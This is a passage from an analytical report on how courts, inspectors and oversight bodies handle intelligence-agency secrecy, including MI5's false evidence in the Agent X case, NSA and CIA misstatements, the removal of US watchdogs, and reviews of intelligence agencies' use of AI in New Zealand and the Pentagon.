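Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, say the ruling was the first time a British court or tribunal had publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. The government's reaction suggests that keeping the secret mattered little by then. Earlier in 2026, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, had told Parliament that he could not discuss the matter for "obvious reasons of national security". After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that the notice "simply requires" Apple to keep its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies, according to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*.

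The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and its exact terms remain secret. A full hearing is due in the first half of 2027. The tribunal can hear two of Apple's five arguments entirely in public. One is that the law does not let ministers demand interception outside Britain. The other is that ministers cannot use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. The government could still avoid a judgment, since it can withdraw or settle a case rather than depart from NCND.

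### A coroner's two summaries

On 17 December 2025, five days after the tribunal refused Kearney's request, the Supreme Court sided with ministers in a case about the death of Liam Paul Thompson. In April 1994, gunmen came through a hole in the barrier between a Catholic and a Protestant neighbourhood and shot Thompson, aged 25, in a taxi in west Belfast. Residents said they had warned the police about the hole that day. Thompson's family suspected that members of the security forces had colluded with the killers.

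The coroner, Louisa Fee, received seven folders of police documents. She accepted a minister's claim that they must stay secret, so her inquest could not consider them. But she wanted to publish a gist of the seventh folder. The PSNI's chief constable objected to her first version, then proposed a vaguer one that he considered harmless. Ministers opposed both, arguing that either would breach NCND. Two lower courts backed the coroner.

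The UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled them. It found that Fee had made several mistakes:

- She gave the minister's view of the danger "proper regard", when she should have accepted it unless it was irrational or had no evidence behind it.
- She decided that the gists removed any serious risk, and so saw no need to weigh that risk against the value of publishing them.
- When she did weigh the two as a fallback, she counted the danger as smaller than the minister had assessed it to be.
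- She never asked ministers what harm the gists might do, and relied on the chief constable instead.
- She ignored a new law that would stop her inquest on 1 May 2024, before she could finish hearing evidence.

The lower courts had also been wrong to ask only whether Fee's decision was reasonable. They should have decided for themselves where the public interest lay. The Supreme Court did so and kept both gists secret.

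The justices gave ministers' view more weight than the chief constable's because ministers answer to voters and can consult every agency. Judges still decide whether the danger outweighs the need for open justice, but they must normally start from the minister's estimate of the danger. The court also dropped an earlier formula under which a coroner could reject that estimate for "cogent or solid reasons".

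Some of the evidence for that estimate was weak. An MI5 officer had sworn that the second gist would damage national security, but he had not read the folder it summarised. The justices criticised his reasons as theoretical and general, and the government accepted that he should have given more detail.

The decision makes it harder to get a gist over a minister's objection, but its facts were unusual. The inquest could no longer reach a verdict, and the justices thought both gists too vague to help explain the death. A gist that answered an important question in a live case would have a better chance of being disclosed.

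Nobody has been held accountable for Thompson's murder, and the chief constable acknowledges that there has never been an effective investigation. Fee thought the case needed a public inquiry, which could hold closed hearings and so use the documents she could not. The Supreme Court agreed that an inquiry was one way to proceed.

### When judges overrule ministers

The tribunal in Apple's case and the Supreme Court in Thompson's applied much the same test, yet Apple won. The government's case against Apple depended on claims about the government's own conduct, such as that it had consistently stayed silent, and the judges could check those claims against newspaper reports and its dealings with American officials. In Thompson's case, Fee disagreed with the minister about how dangerous a gist would be, but did not find his view irrational or unsupported.

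Judges are therefore most likely to reject an NCND claim when the government has already said too much. A government that keeps quiet, even with journalists, will be much harder to challenge, even if its fears are exaggerated. Unlike most complainants, Apple also knew the truth from the start and could afford to sue twice.

### Ruling on an AI system that may not exist

Suppose Liberty suspects that GCHQ uses an AI model to read intercepted messages and score people as possible threats, and GCHQ will neither confirm nor deny it. The tribunal could ask both sides to assume that the model scans every message from certain cables, gives each sender a score, and shows analysts only the highest scorers.

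The judges could then rule in public on whether scoring someone interferes with their privacy if no human ever reads their messages, whether existing warrants cover the scoring, and whether an analyst must be able to explain a score before acting on it. If GCHQ had such a system, it would have to follow the ruling, but the ruling would not establish that the system exists.

It would also be only as useful as the assumptions. If the parties agreed to assume that an analyst checked every flag, but the real system put people on a watchlist automatically, the tribunal might approve a practice that GCHQ was not following. Liberty could not detect the difference, but the judges could if they compared the assumed facts with GCHQ's records in closed session and had an adviser who understood the technology.

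Delay is another problem. The tribunal's first attempt to hear Apple's case on assumed facts failed when the government reportedly replaced the notice. An agency may replace an AI model several times while a case is pending, so the assumed facts should describe what the system does to people rather than specify a particular product.

After ruling on the law, the tribunal could examine in secret whether GCHQ had scored any of the complainants. If GCHQ had scored any of them unlawfully, the tribunal could tell them and order GCHQ to delete the scores, much as it ordered GCHQ to destroy al-Saadi's documents. A complainant whom GCHQ had scored lawfully would get the same reply as one it had never scored, and neither could tell from that reply whether GCHQ had the model.

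## What happens when an agency misleads its overseers?

The tribunal could make such checks only if GCHQ gave it honest answers and complete records, and agencies have not always done so. Between 2022 and 2024, MI5 gave false evidence to the High Court and the tribunal, and false assurances to the inspectors who supervise it. The false statements were about whether MI5 had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its informers are.

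### The calls to the BBC

In June 2020 Daniel De Simone, a BBC journalist, was investigating a violent right-wing extremist whom the courts call X. MI5's head of communications rang him, told him that X was an MI5 agent, and tried to persuade him to leave X out of a forthcoming programme. The two men spoke nine times, twice for 40 minutes or more, according to the High Court's *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (2025). The MI5 officer also departed from the policy of neither confirming nor denying (NCND) when they discussed five other people De Simone was looking into.

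By late 2021 De Simone was preparing another story, which alleged that X had abused two former partners and had tried to terrorise and control one of them, known as Beth, by telling her he worked for MI5. The BBC wanted to name him. MI5's director general, Sir Ken McCallum, rang the head of the BBC to cast doubt on the story, according to the BBC's *MI5 lied to courts to protect violent neo-Nazi spy*. In January 2022 the Attorney General, the government's chief law officer, applied for an injunction.

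In a signed statement supporting the application, an MI5 deputy director known as Witness A said that in June 2020 MI5 had "neither confirmed nor denied" that X was an agent. He had not made the calls himself. The judge relied partly on this evidence in deciding to hear some of the case in closed proceedings, with special advocates representing the BBC. In April he let the BBC broadcast its story as long as it did not identify X.

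The BBC has never asked the court to lift that restriction, so the false evidence may not have changed the main result. But if the judge had known that MI5 had already told De Simone about X, he would have had less reason to keep the same information from the BBC's lawyers.

### No notes

De Simone told the court in February 2022 that Witness A's account differed from his own memory "in various respects", without saying how. The special advocates asked for MI5's notes of the calls. Government lawyers replied that there were none. They argued that this was evidence that MI5 had kept to NCND, because staff would have recorded any exception. The High Court later said that the lack of notes should have made MI5 less confident.

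The special advocates sent eleven more questions. They asked how Witness A could be so certain, and whether the officer who had made the calls could give a statement. Five days before the main hearing, the government's lawyers answered that a statement from the officer was unnecessary. They also said, incorrectly, that MI5 had no policy of taking notes of all calls with journalists.

De Simone could have settled the matter quickly, but the special advocates had already read the secret papers and could not discuss them with him without permission. He did not see the advocates' exchange with the government until March 2025.

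### The inspectors change their finding

Inspectors from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) came much closer to the truth. In August 2022 they read MI5's file on X and found a record authorising the head of communications to tell the BBC about X if necessary. They concluded that he had done so. In a draft report that MI5 received in February 2023, they called the decision "extraordinary" and criticised the lack of records explaining it.

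In October 2023 MI5 wrote to the inspectors denying that it had ever taken any such decision, according to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *BETH v Security Service* (2025). The commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, replied in December that the documents still supported his inspectors' finding, and asked for any records from the time that showed otherwise. MI5 had none. It instead sent firm assurances and copies of its evidence in the BBC case (IPCO, 2025). In March 2024 Leveson accepted MI5's word and removed the finding.

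IPCO later explained that the answer had made little difference to its own work, because MI5 should have kept a clear record whether or not it had told the BBC. The final report criticised MI5 for not keeping one. IPCO's explanation is reasonable for an inspector, but judges were relying on the same answer for other purposes.

Beth had meanwhile brought a claim in the tribunal, arguing that MI5 had failed to protect her from X. Counsel to the tribunal saw the letters between MI5 and the inspectors but felt unable to challenge the inspectors' final conclusion. Beth's lawyers never saw the letters. The tribunal relied on the inspectors' conclusion and the High Court's earlier ruling. But the inspectors had deferred to evidence from the High Court, and all of that evidence came from one officer's account of his own phone calls.

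In May 2024 MI5's barrister told the tribunal that confirming X's role to Beth, even privately, would break a fundamental guarantee that MI5 gives its agents. The tribunal agreed and praised the "extensive lengths" to which MI5 had gone to uphold NCND. MI5 had not mentioned that its own policies allowed exceptions. One exception let staff depart from NCND to stop a damaging news story, if the director general or a deputy approved and staff kept a full written record.

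### The recording

In November 2024, De Simone told MI5 that the BBC planned to report what had happened. Government lawyers replied that MI5 stood by "the entirety" of Witness A's account, and invited him to produce evidence. He had recorded one of the calls, and MI5's lawyers went to the BBC's offices on 13 December to listen to it. Five days later, the government warned the judge that its evidence might be wrong.

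MI5 apologised in January 2025 but refused until late May to confirm or deny that X was an agent. It did so even though it accepted that its own officer had departed from NCND and did not really dispute the recording. The judges called this position "patently unrealistic" and noted that it cast doubt on De Simone's honesty when he had been telling the truth.

Two inquiries, one run by MI5 staff and the other by Sir Jonathan Jones, formerly the government's most senior legal official, cleared MI5 of deliberate deception. Neither asked De Simone what he remembered or what else he had recorded. MI5 gave the court a public version of Jones's report that left out the inspectors' original finding. Both Jones and a senior MI5 officer described that version as fair and accurate. The special advocates pressed for the secret version, and MI5 handed it over only when the judge indicated that he would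 probably order its disclosure.

On 2 July 2025 the High Court ruled that it could not rely on either inquiry. It found that MI5 had misled the court, the tribunal, the special advocates and the commissioner, and that all these safeguards depend on MI5's candour. At the end of July the tribunal set aside its 2024 ruling on "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND).

### The Goldring report

The prime minister ordered a new investigation in September 2025. Leveson's deputy, Sir John Goldring, led it. Goldring worked for one of the bodies that MI5 had misled, so he was not a complete outsider, but his findings were much harsher than those of the earlier inquiries. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) gives the main ones, published on 16 July 2026:

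- The head of communications did not have proper authorisation to tell De Simone about X, despite the record on the file.
- He knew throughout what he had done, and did not report it.
- Other people in MI5 also knew, but a false account took hold anyway.
- MI5 wrongly assured the inspectors more than once that it had kept to NCND, and should certainly have checked further before the second assurance.
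- MI5 officers broke their duty of candour, which requires public bodies to give a court all the relevant facts, including unhelpful ones. Lawyers had assumed that the people supplying information for witness statements understood this duty, and did not explain it to them.

Beth's lawyers say in the Centre for Women's Justice's *CWJ responds to inspectorate's findings that MI5 'lied' to courts* that Goldring found at least one senior officer had lied repeatedly over several years, including to the later investigations. Irwin Mitchell's *MI5, Agent X and False Evidence to the Courts* (2026) says a second senior officer helped maintain the false account by misrepresenting what he had been told.

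*UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (Lawless, 2026) reports that MI5 had apologised to Beth and paid her compensation earlier in 2026. McCallum has started a programme of reforms, and the Home Secretary promised tighter oversight. Leveson said that his inspectors would monitor the programme and that he would report publicly if it fell short. The inspectors reached the right conclusion in 2024 but then abandoned it, so they will need to be more stubborn this time.

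### No contempt case

Knowingly giving a court false evidence can be contempt, which judges can punish with prison. On 3 November 2026 the High Court decided not to begin contempt proceedings against any officer, McCallum or MI5 itself, because doing so would not be in the public interest. It left open the possibility of police passing evidence of a crime to prosecutors, according to The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026).

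In *Spies and judges*, Green criticizes the court's reasons. The judges said that a fine would take money from counterterrorism, but water companies and charities routinely pay fines with money they could have put to better use. The judges also doubted that MI5 has its own legal identity, but courts hold chief constables liable for their forces. Green thinks the judges had a stronger reason when they said that they could not simply adopt Goldring's disputed findings, though courts exist to test disputed evidence. Because the High Court saw no public interest, Green doubts that prosecutors will see one.

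MI5 officers have faced some consequences. Enikos' *Σκάνδαλο στην MI5* (2026), a Greek news report, mentions resignations and disciplinary proceedings. But more than four years after Witness A signed his statement, no court has punished anyone for the false evidence.

### The NSA and the surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret American court that approves intelligence surveillance, usually hears only from the government. From 2006 it let the NSA collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, on the condition that analysts searched them only for numbers they reasonably suspected were linked to terrorism.

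The NSA also kept an "alert list" of numbers, which it compared with the new records every day. It told the court that these numbers met the same standard, but in January 2009 only 1,935 of the 17,835 did, or about 11%. Justice Department lawyers discovered the problem after an NSA briefing that month and reported it to the court.

In an order that March, Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the NSA had broken the court's rules so often that this part of the system had "never functioned effectively". The NSA said that no single person had fully understood how the system worked, and that the staff who reviewed its reports to the court had not agreed on what the terms in them meant. For the next six months, the NSA had to get the court's approval for each number it wanted to search, except in emergencies.

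In May 2011, the government made another correction, this time about Upstream, the programme that collects messages from internet cables. The court had understood that the NSA was collecting individual messages to, from or about its targets. The government now admitted that the equipment also picked up bundles of messages, some of which had nothing to do with any target. Judge John Bates had the NSA examine a sample of about 50,000 items. From the results, he estimated that the agency was collecting as many as 56,000 messages a year between people who were all inside the United States.

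In October 2011 Bates ruled that the NSA's rules for handling the bundles broke both the law and the Constitution. He complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted to a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme. The NSA tightened its rules, and the court approved them the following month. The government declassified both rulings in 2013, after Snowden's leaks.

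### Clapper's answer to the Senate

On 12 March 2013 James Clapper, who oversaw the American intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, testified publicly to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Senator Ron Wyden asked him whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper said, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." At the time, the NSA was collecting the phone records of nearly everyone in the country.

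Wyden already knew this from secret briefings. He had sent Clapper the question a day in advance, and his staff later offered Clapper's office a chance to correct the answer. But the programme was classified, so Wyden could not contradict Clapper in public. The public learned that the answer was wrong in June, when newspapers published the leaked order to Verizon.

Clapper first said he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could. He then wrote to the committee that his answer had been "clearly erroneous" because he had not been thinking of the phone records programme. These explanations are hard to reconcile, since choosing the least untruthful answer requires some idea of the true one. Prosecutors never charged him, and he kept his job until January 2017.

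Clapper could have refused to answer in public and offered to reply in a closed session. Listeners might have guessed the truth from his refusal, but he would not have told them anything false.

### The CIA and the Senate's computers

In 2009 the same committee began investigating the CIA's detention and interrogation of prisoners. The CIA made the Senate staff read its documents in a CIA-controlled building, on a computer network with a separate section for the staff's work. The staff found an internal CIA review on the network that supported some of their criticisms. CIA officials had not meant to share the review, and they searched the Senate's section to find out how the staff had got it.

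The CIA's director, John Brennan, told the committee's leaders about the search privately in January 2014. The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, denounced the search in a speech to the Senate on 11 March. Asked the same day whether the CIA had hacked into Senate computers, Brennan said that "nothing could be further from the truth". He may have been objecting to the word "hacked", since he had already admitted to the search, but the public took his answer as a denial.

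In July the CIA's inspector general, David Buckley, reported that five CIA employees had improperly entered the Senate's section of the network or arranged for others to do so, and that three of them had not been candid with his investigators. The CIA had also asked the Justice Department to consider prosecuting Senate staff, a request Buckley found was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody, and a board that Brennan had appointed recommended no discipline, partly because the CIA and the committee had never clearly agreed the rules for the network.

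### How the truth came out

| Episode | What officials said | How the truth came out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent X | MI5 had kept to NCND with the BBC | A journalist's recording |
| Phone records, 2009 | The numbers on the alert list met the court's standard | The government reported it |
| Upstream, 2011 | The NSA collected individual messages linked to its targets | The government reported it |
| Clapper, 2013 | The NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans | A leak |
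| Senate computers, 2014 | The CIA had not hacked into them | The inspector general's investigation |

The government corrected two of these five statements itself, and two others were corrected because of an outsider or a leak. The CIA's case was the only one that an overseer resolved through his own access to people and records, and Buckley knew where to look because Brennan had disclosed the search.

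Five well-known episodes cannot show how often agencies mislead their overseers, because nobody can count the falsehoods that were never exposed. Beth's lawyers make this point in the Centre for Women's Justice's *IPCO report confirms 'serious failings’ by MI5 to manage the risks*. The public learned how badly MI5 had managed X only because he told Beth about his work and MI5 eventually had to confirm it.

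Access to records was more useful in the Agent X case than the table suggests. The inspectors reached the right conclusion from MI5's own file more than two years before MI5's lawyers heard the recording. They abandoned that conclusion because they gave an unsupported denial more weight than a document. An inspector could instead presume that an agency did what its records authorised unless the agency can produce evidence that it did not. Inspectors could also tell judges directly about such a dispute, since MI5 did not tell the High Court that the commissioner disagreed with its evidence.

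### Lies and ignorance

The head of communications knew the truth about his calls. The NSA's failure in 2009 was different, because it had described to a court a system it had built but that no single employee fully understood. MI5 has had similar trouble. *CIR summary for publication* (2019), an earlier review of MI5's compliance with surveillance law, found no attempt to hide information. But MI5 had told the Home Office too little, too slowly, about problems relevant to the minister's decisions to approve warrants.

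Ignorance is probably a common cause of false statements about AI, because staff can start using a tool long before their superiors work out how to describe it. Suppose a parliamentary committee asks in secret whether a military headquarters uses AI to suggest targets. The official who replies asks each unit, and each says no. But one unit uses a mapping program whose latest update added a language model that ranks the sites on the screen, and its analysts think of this feature as a sorting button. The official therefore gives a false answer in good faith, and the threat of punishment would not have made it more accurate.

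The High Court's advice on written evidence would help with this kind of mistake. Witness A had spoken for MI5 as a whole but relied on a colleague's memory. The judges said that a witness in that position should name the people who supplied the information, say how sure those people were, and say whether anyone had checked their account. An official who had to do this when answering the targeting question would soon discover that nobody had inspected the software.

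The same advice might not have stopped the head of communications, who could have confirmed his false account in writing. De Simone's recording exposed him because it was outside his control. The nearest equivalent for an AI tool is an automatic log that users cannot edit and inspectors can read directly.

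## What have inspectors with access to secrets found?

Inspectors can read such a log only if they know the system exists and have permission to examine it. On paper, American inspectors general already have broad permission. The law entitles them to their agency's records and lets them subpoena documents from outside the government, but most cannot force former officials to answer questions.

Presidents can dismiss the inspectors general of the large departments, though they must tell Congress first. Some department heads can also stop an inquiry. The Secretary of Defense may bar the Pentagon's inspector general from starting or finishing one that needs sensitive intelligence or operational plans, if he decides national security requires it. Congress must be told within 30 days.

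Nobody had to use these powers during Stellar Wind, a secret surveillance programme that began in 2001, because the White House decided who could know about it and for years excluded most of the people whose job was to raise objections.

### Ten months without an inspector

On 4 October 2001 President Bush authorised the NSA to intercept certain international calls and emails without a warrant, and to collect records of Americans' phone calls and emails in bulk. When he acknowledged the programme in December 2005, he mentioned only the interceptions.

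The NSA's inspector general, Joel Brenner, then an appointee of the agency's own director, got access in August 2002. His office's later history of the programme, which Snowden leaked in draft, records several explanations for the delay. The agency's general counsel said the president would not allow access sooner. The director, Michael Hayden, thought giving Brenner access had made little sense while nobody knew how long the programme would last, and remembered having to argue for it with the White House. Brenner pointed out that he had only taken the job that April.

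Early in 2003, Brenner's office learned that NSA staff had recorded violations of the president's order but had not passed them to the officials who were supposed to receive such reports, because none of those officials had clearance to read them.

His access was still incomplete. He could check whether analysts were following the president's order but not whether the order was lawful, because the White House would not show the NSA the Justice Department's legal opinion.

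### One lawyer's opinion

John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department office that advises the government on the law, had written that opinion alone. The White House had cleared only three people in the department, and Yoo's boss was not among them. When Yoo left in 2003, his successors got access and found that he had described some of the collection inaccurately. He had also ignored a leading Supreme Court case on the limits of presidential power. By March 2004 the department's leaders were ready to resign over the programme, and Bush changed it.

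As in Pozen's example of the assassination plot, letting in a few more lawyers was enough to produce an objection.

In early 2006 members of Congress asked the department's ethics office to examine whether the lawyers who approved the programme had behaved properly. The office's head, Marshall Jarrett, requested clearances for his staff but did not get them, and in May he told Congress that he had closed the inquiry because he could not investigate without access. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales testified that July that Bush himself had decided to refuse the clearances. Jarrett complained that the lawyers and FBI agents looking for the source of the leak had received theirs promptly.

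The department's inspector general got access in November 2006, and the ethics office reopened its inquiry a year later, after Gonzales resigned. Withholding clearances had delayed the ethics inquiry by about 18 months without any official having to forbid it.

### The 2009 report and the full text

In 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general of five agencies to review the programme together. In an unclassified report published on 10 July 2009, they called the reliance on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate". Intelligence officials told them that the programme was useful, but most struggled to name a case in which it had directly contributed to a success. Secrecy had also made the programme less useful, because too few working-level CIA staff had access to make full use of its output. Yoo and several other former officials declined to be interviewed, and the inspectors could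 not compel them.

The public version called the bulk collection "other intelligence activities". A reader in 2009 could not have learned from it that the NSA was still collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, by then with the secret surveillance court's approval.

The New York Times sued for the full report, and the government released it with redactions in April 2015, more than thirteen years after the programme began. It contained figures that were not in the summary. The FBI had studied a sample of the tips it received from the programme between 2001 and 2004 and found that 1.2% had made a significant contribution, such as identifying a terrorist. It then reviewed the tips from warrantless wiretapping between August 2004 and January 2006 and found that none had been useful.

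### The Oversight Board and the phone records

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress made an independent agency in 2007, reviews counterterrorism programmes. It has five seats, and at most three members may belong to the same party. Members have clearances and can demand records from agencies.

The board reviewed the phone records programme only after Snowden's leak revealed it, but unlike outsiders, it could test what officials said about the programme's value. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It knew of one case in seven years in which the programme had arguably identified an unknown terrorism suspect, the San Diego taxi driver Basaaly Moalin, and it thought the FBI might well have found him anyway.

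The board concluded, by three votes to two, that the programme had no sound legal basis and should end. The two dissenters thought it was lawful and worth keeping with stronger safeguards. The Second and Ninth Circuits later agreed with the majority that the programme was illegal.

In July 2014, however, the board found that the core of another programme, which targeted foreigners abroad under the 2008 law, was legal and valuable.

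### The board loses its quorum

On 21 January 2025 a White House personnel official emailed two of the board's Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, telling them to resign within two days or lose their jobs. Neither resigned, and the administration fired both, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. A third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, also lost her seat but did not join the lawsuit that followed (Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025)). That left one Republican on the board.

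The board cannot issue reports as a board without a quorum of three members. PCLOB's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a short notice about the board's own use of AI, mentions that the board still lacked a quorum that September.

LeBlanc and Felten won their case in May 2025. Judge Reggie Walton, who had criticised the NSA's phone records system in 2009 while serving on the surveillance court, held that the president could remove board members only for cause. Otherwise, he wrote, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

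The government appealed, and on 1 July the D.C. Circuit suspended Walton's order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The judges thought the government would probably win. The president can normally remove officials of this rank at will unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise, and the judges found no such provision in the board's statute.

The D.C. Circuit then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to fire members of independent agencies. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reports that in mid-2026 the justices held that this power is unlimited. The ruling makes LeBlanc and Felten's case much harder to win. They had apparently not lost it by 13 November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties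 Watchdog*, was still urging the court to rule for the board's independence.

Even a victory might not revive the board. Felten's term was due to end on 29 January 2025, days after he was fired, and Walton's order let him stay for at most a year beyond that. LeBlanc's term lasts until January 2028, but if he rejoined the one remaining member, the board would still be one member short of a quorum.

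### Seventeen inspectors general

On 24 January 2025, three days after the emails to the board, President Trump removed 17 inspectors general. They included Robert Storch of the Defense Department, formerly the NSA's inspector general.

Trump had also fired inspectors general in his first term, saying only that he had lost confidence in them. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring "detailed and case-specific reasons" and 30 days' notice, as Law & Crime recounts. He gave neither in January 2025, and Storch and seven others sued.

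In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate the inspectors he had fired, according to Government Executive (2025). She held that they had not shown irreparable harm, since Trump could give proper notice and remove them again 30 days later. By then he had nominated replacements at five agencies, and the Senate had confirmed one nominee (CBS News). The inspectors' lawsuit, which also seeks back pay, was still open in August 2026.

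The notice rule lets a president choose his inspectors but gives Congress a month to ask why one is leaving, perhaps in the middle of an awkward inquiry. Congress loses that month if a president can skip the notice and the courts will not undo the removal.

A reasonable argument for letting the president remove officials is that voters elect him to run the executive branch and can't hold him responsible for officials he can't remove. The argument is weakest for secret programmes, because voters can't judge how he runs programmes they have never heard of.

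An inspector's usefulness also depends only partly on legal independence. Brenner owed his job to the head of the agency he was inspecting, and his office still found unreported violations within months of getting access. Jarrett's office, which reported to the attorney general, found nothing because it could not start.

### New Zealand's review of AI

Brendan Horsley, New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, has given the clearest public account of how spy agencies use AI. He oversees the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS), which investigates threats such as terrorism and espionage, and the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), which intercepts communications.

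In August 2024 Horsley published a research report on AI rules in New Zealand and abroad, how intelligence agencies might use AI, and the difficulties of overseeing that use. He then examined what the two agencies did and wrote a classified report on how they assess, approve, deploy and govern AI systems, and what those systems are. *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026), published in June 2026, is a three-page summary of the classified report.

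His main finding was that neither agency had let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs for decisions. They used it to speed up slow work, such as searching large or disorganised collections of data for material to pass to human analysts. He judged that both agencies had approached AI cautiously, and had the impression that staff understood the need for a person to check its output.

Record-keeping was less satisfactory. Guidance on AI tools was spread across the agencies' document systems, and Horsley warned that vital information could become scattered as the number of tools grew. He wanted each tool to have one authoritative, current and easily found source of information. Some of the documentation also described risks poorly, though the agencies told him they were fixing some of the gaps.

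The agencies have set up a group of technical, legal and other experts to deal with this. Its tasks include writing a framework for AI risks, building a central register of the systems in use, and reporting to senior managers and to Horsley's office. The framework did not yet exist when Horsley wrote. He plans to check it for uses that approach or exceed the agencies' limits on acceptable risk.

Horsley also explained that New Zealand's Intelligence and Security Act does not mention AI, so whether a use is lawful depends on what the agency does with it. The agencies need no authorisation to test a tool on dummy data. They need a warrant to use AI in covert surveillance of a private place, but the warrant authorises the surveillance, not the AI. An official could therefore approve a warrant without considering how software will process the results, unless the application happens to explain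 it.

The agencies also have not signed New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, in which many public bodies promise to be open about their algorithms and give people a way to challenge decisions. Horsley accepted that the charter suits bodies that do not work in secret, and found that the agencies' own policies reasonably matched its principles as far as practicable.

He left out technical capabilities and operations because the law forbids him to expose the agencies' methods. The summary does not name any tools or suppliers, or give the number of tools in use. It contains no error rates, no account of particular operations, and no description of how he tested what the agencies told him.

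Even so, Horsley's review confirmed much that other governments refuse to discuss. The public now knows that both agencies use AI, broadly what they use it for, and what they were not doing with it at the time. Pozen recommends this sort of general description, and Horsley could give it without identifying a product that an adversary could attack.

### The Pentagon's 378 uses

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the government for Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head at will. On 14 October 2026, GAO published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how well the Pentagon was following its own "Responsible AI" policy, a set of principles and procedures meant to make its AI systems lawful and trustworthy.

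Pentagon officials told GAO auditors that, as of February 2026, the department had reported 378 uses of AI. That number is informative because the Pentagon does not have to file the list of AI uses that other agencies submit, as GAO noted in an earlier report. The officials were still collecting information and thought the true total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

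The auditors looked more closely at ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI project. The projects included software that recognises targets automatically and AI agents. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, mentions another that sees through camouflage. The answers were uneven:

| What officials said about their project | Out of 10 |
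|---|---|
| They had set up or begun to set up an oversight body | 9 |
| The system's outputs would be monitored continuously after deployment | 7 |
| They did not know whether the outputs would be monitored | 3 |
| They had identified operational risks | 6 |
| They had not identified operational risks | 4 |
| No requirement for the project matched the Responsible AI principles | 4 |

The ten projects are fewer than 3% of the 378, and GAO warned that they do not represent the whole department. The survey also recorded what officials said about their own projects in the summer of 2025. If an official said that a system would be monitored, someone would have to check later whether it was.

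The ten included two intelligence agencies, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, but not the NSA. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the report, highlights two answers relevant to secret work. The Marine Corps said the department's Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The Air Force said companies' proprietary models did not provide enough information about their data, algorithms or other characteristics.

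If the Marine Corps is right, staff lack the department's safety tools on the very networks where outsiders can see least.

The Pentagon's internal oversight was also thin. The office in charge of Responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Officials did not expect to fill the rest while the department was reorganising the office. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it has no charter setting how often it should meet. In April 2026, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks it set itself in 2022.

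GAO recommended a charter for the council and a plan for the staffing problem. The Pentagon agreed to both by email, which is a weak commitment given how it has treated earlier advice. GAO had previously asked it to set a timeline for working out who belongs to its AI workforce. As of September 2025, that recommendation was still open and the department had provided no recent information.

The Pentagon's inspector general had found similar problems before Storch's removal. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2025) examined the office in charge of the department's AI. According to a DoD OIG press release, the office was late with both an AI policy and a plan for carrying out its AI strategy, and the delay had left people unsure which office was responsible for what. The inspector general asked for comments on the evaluation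 by 13 February 2025, three weeks after Trump removed Storch.

None of this shows whether a particular system works or has been misused. GAO and the inspector general audited management (offices, plans, posts and meetings). Horsley examined the systems two agencies were using but published far less detail about what he saw.

### Reviews elsewhere

In 2022, the inspectors general of the NSA and the Defense Department completed a joint evaluation of how the NSA was integrating AI into its work, but the public has not been able to read it. The ACLU sued in 2024 for the evaluation and other records about the agency's AI.

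In May 2026, Australia's intelligence inspector published a statement about its own use of AI, not that of the agencies it inspects. IGIS (2026) reported that the office does not use AI in its oversight work and had begun limited tests for administrative, policy and legal tasks. It described itself as a small agency with limited resources. If the agencies it inspects adopt AI much faster than it does, it could struggle to oversee them, because a few inspectors reading files by hand can check only a small share of what an automated system produces.

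In Britain, the campaign group Privacy International published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* in November 2026. The report concludes that the intelligence agencies are "likely" using AI to summarise and translate text, find important items in large datasets, and profile people. It also argues that Britain's surveillance law leaves serious gaps. As an outsider, Privacy International could say only that these uses were likely, whereas Horsley could state similar facts about New Zealand's agencies outright because he had access inside them.

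### How much a public summary proves

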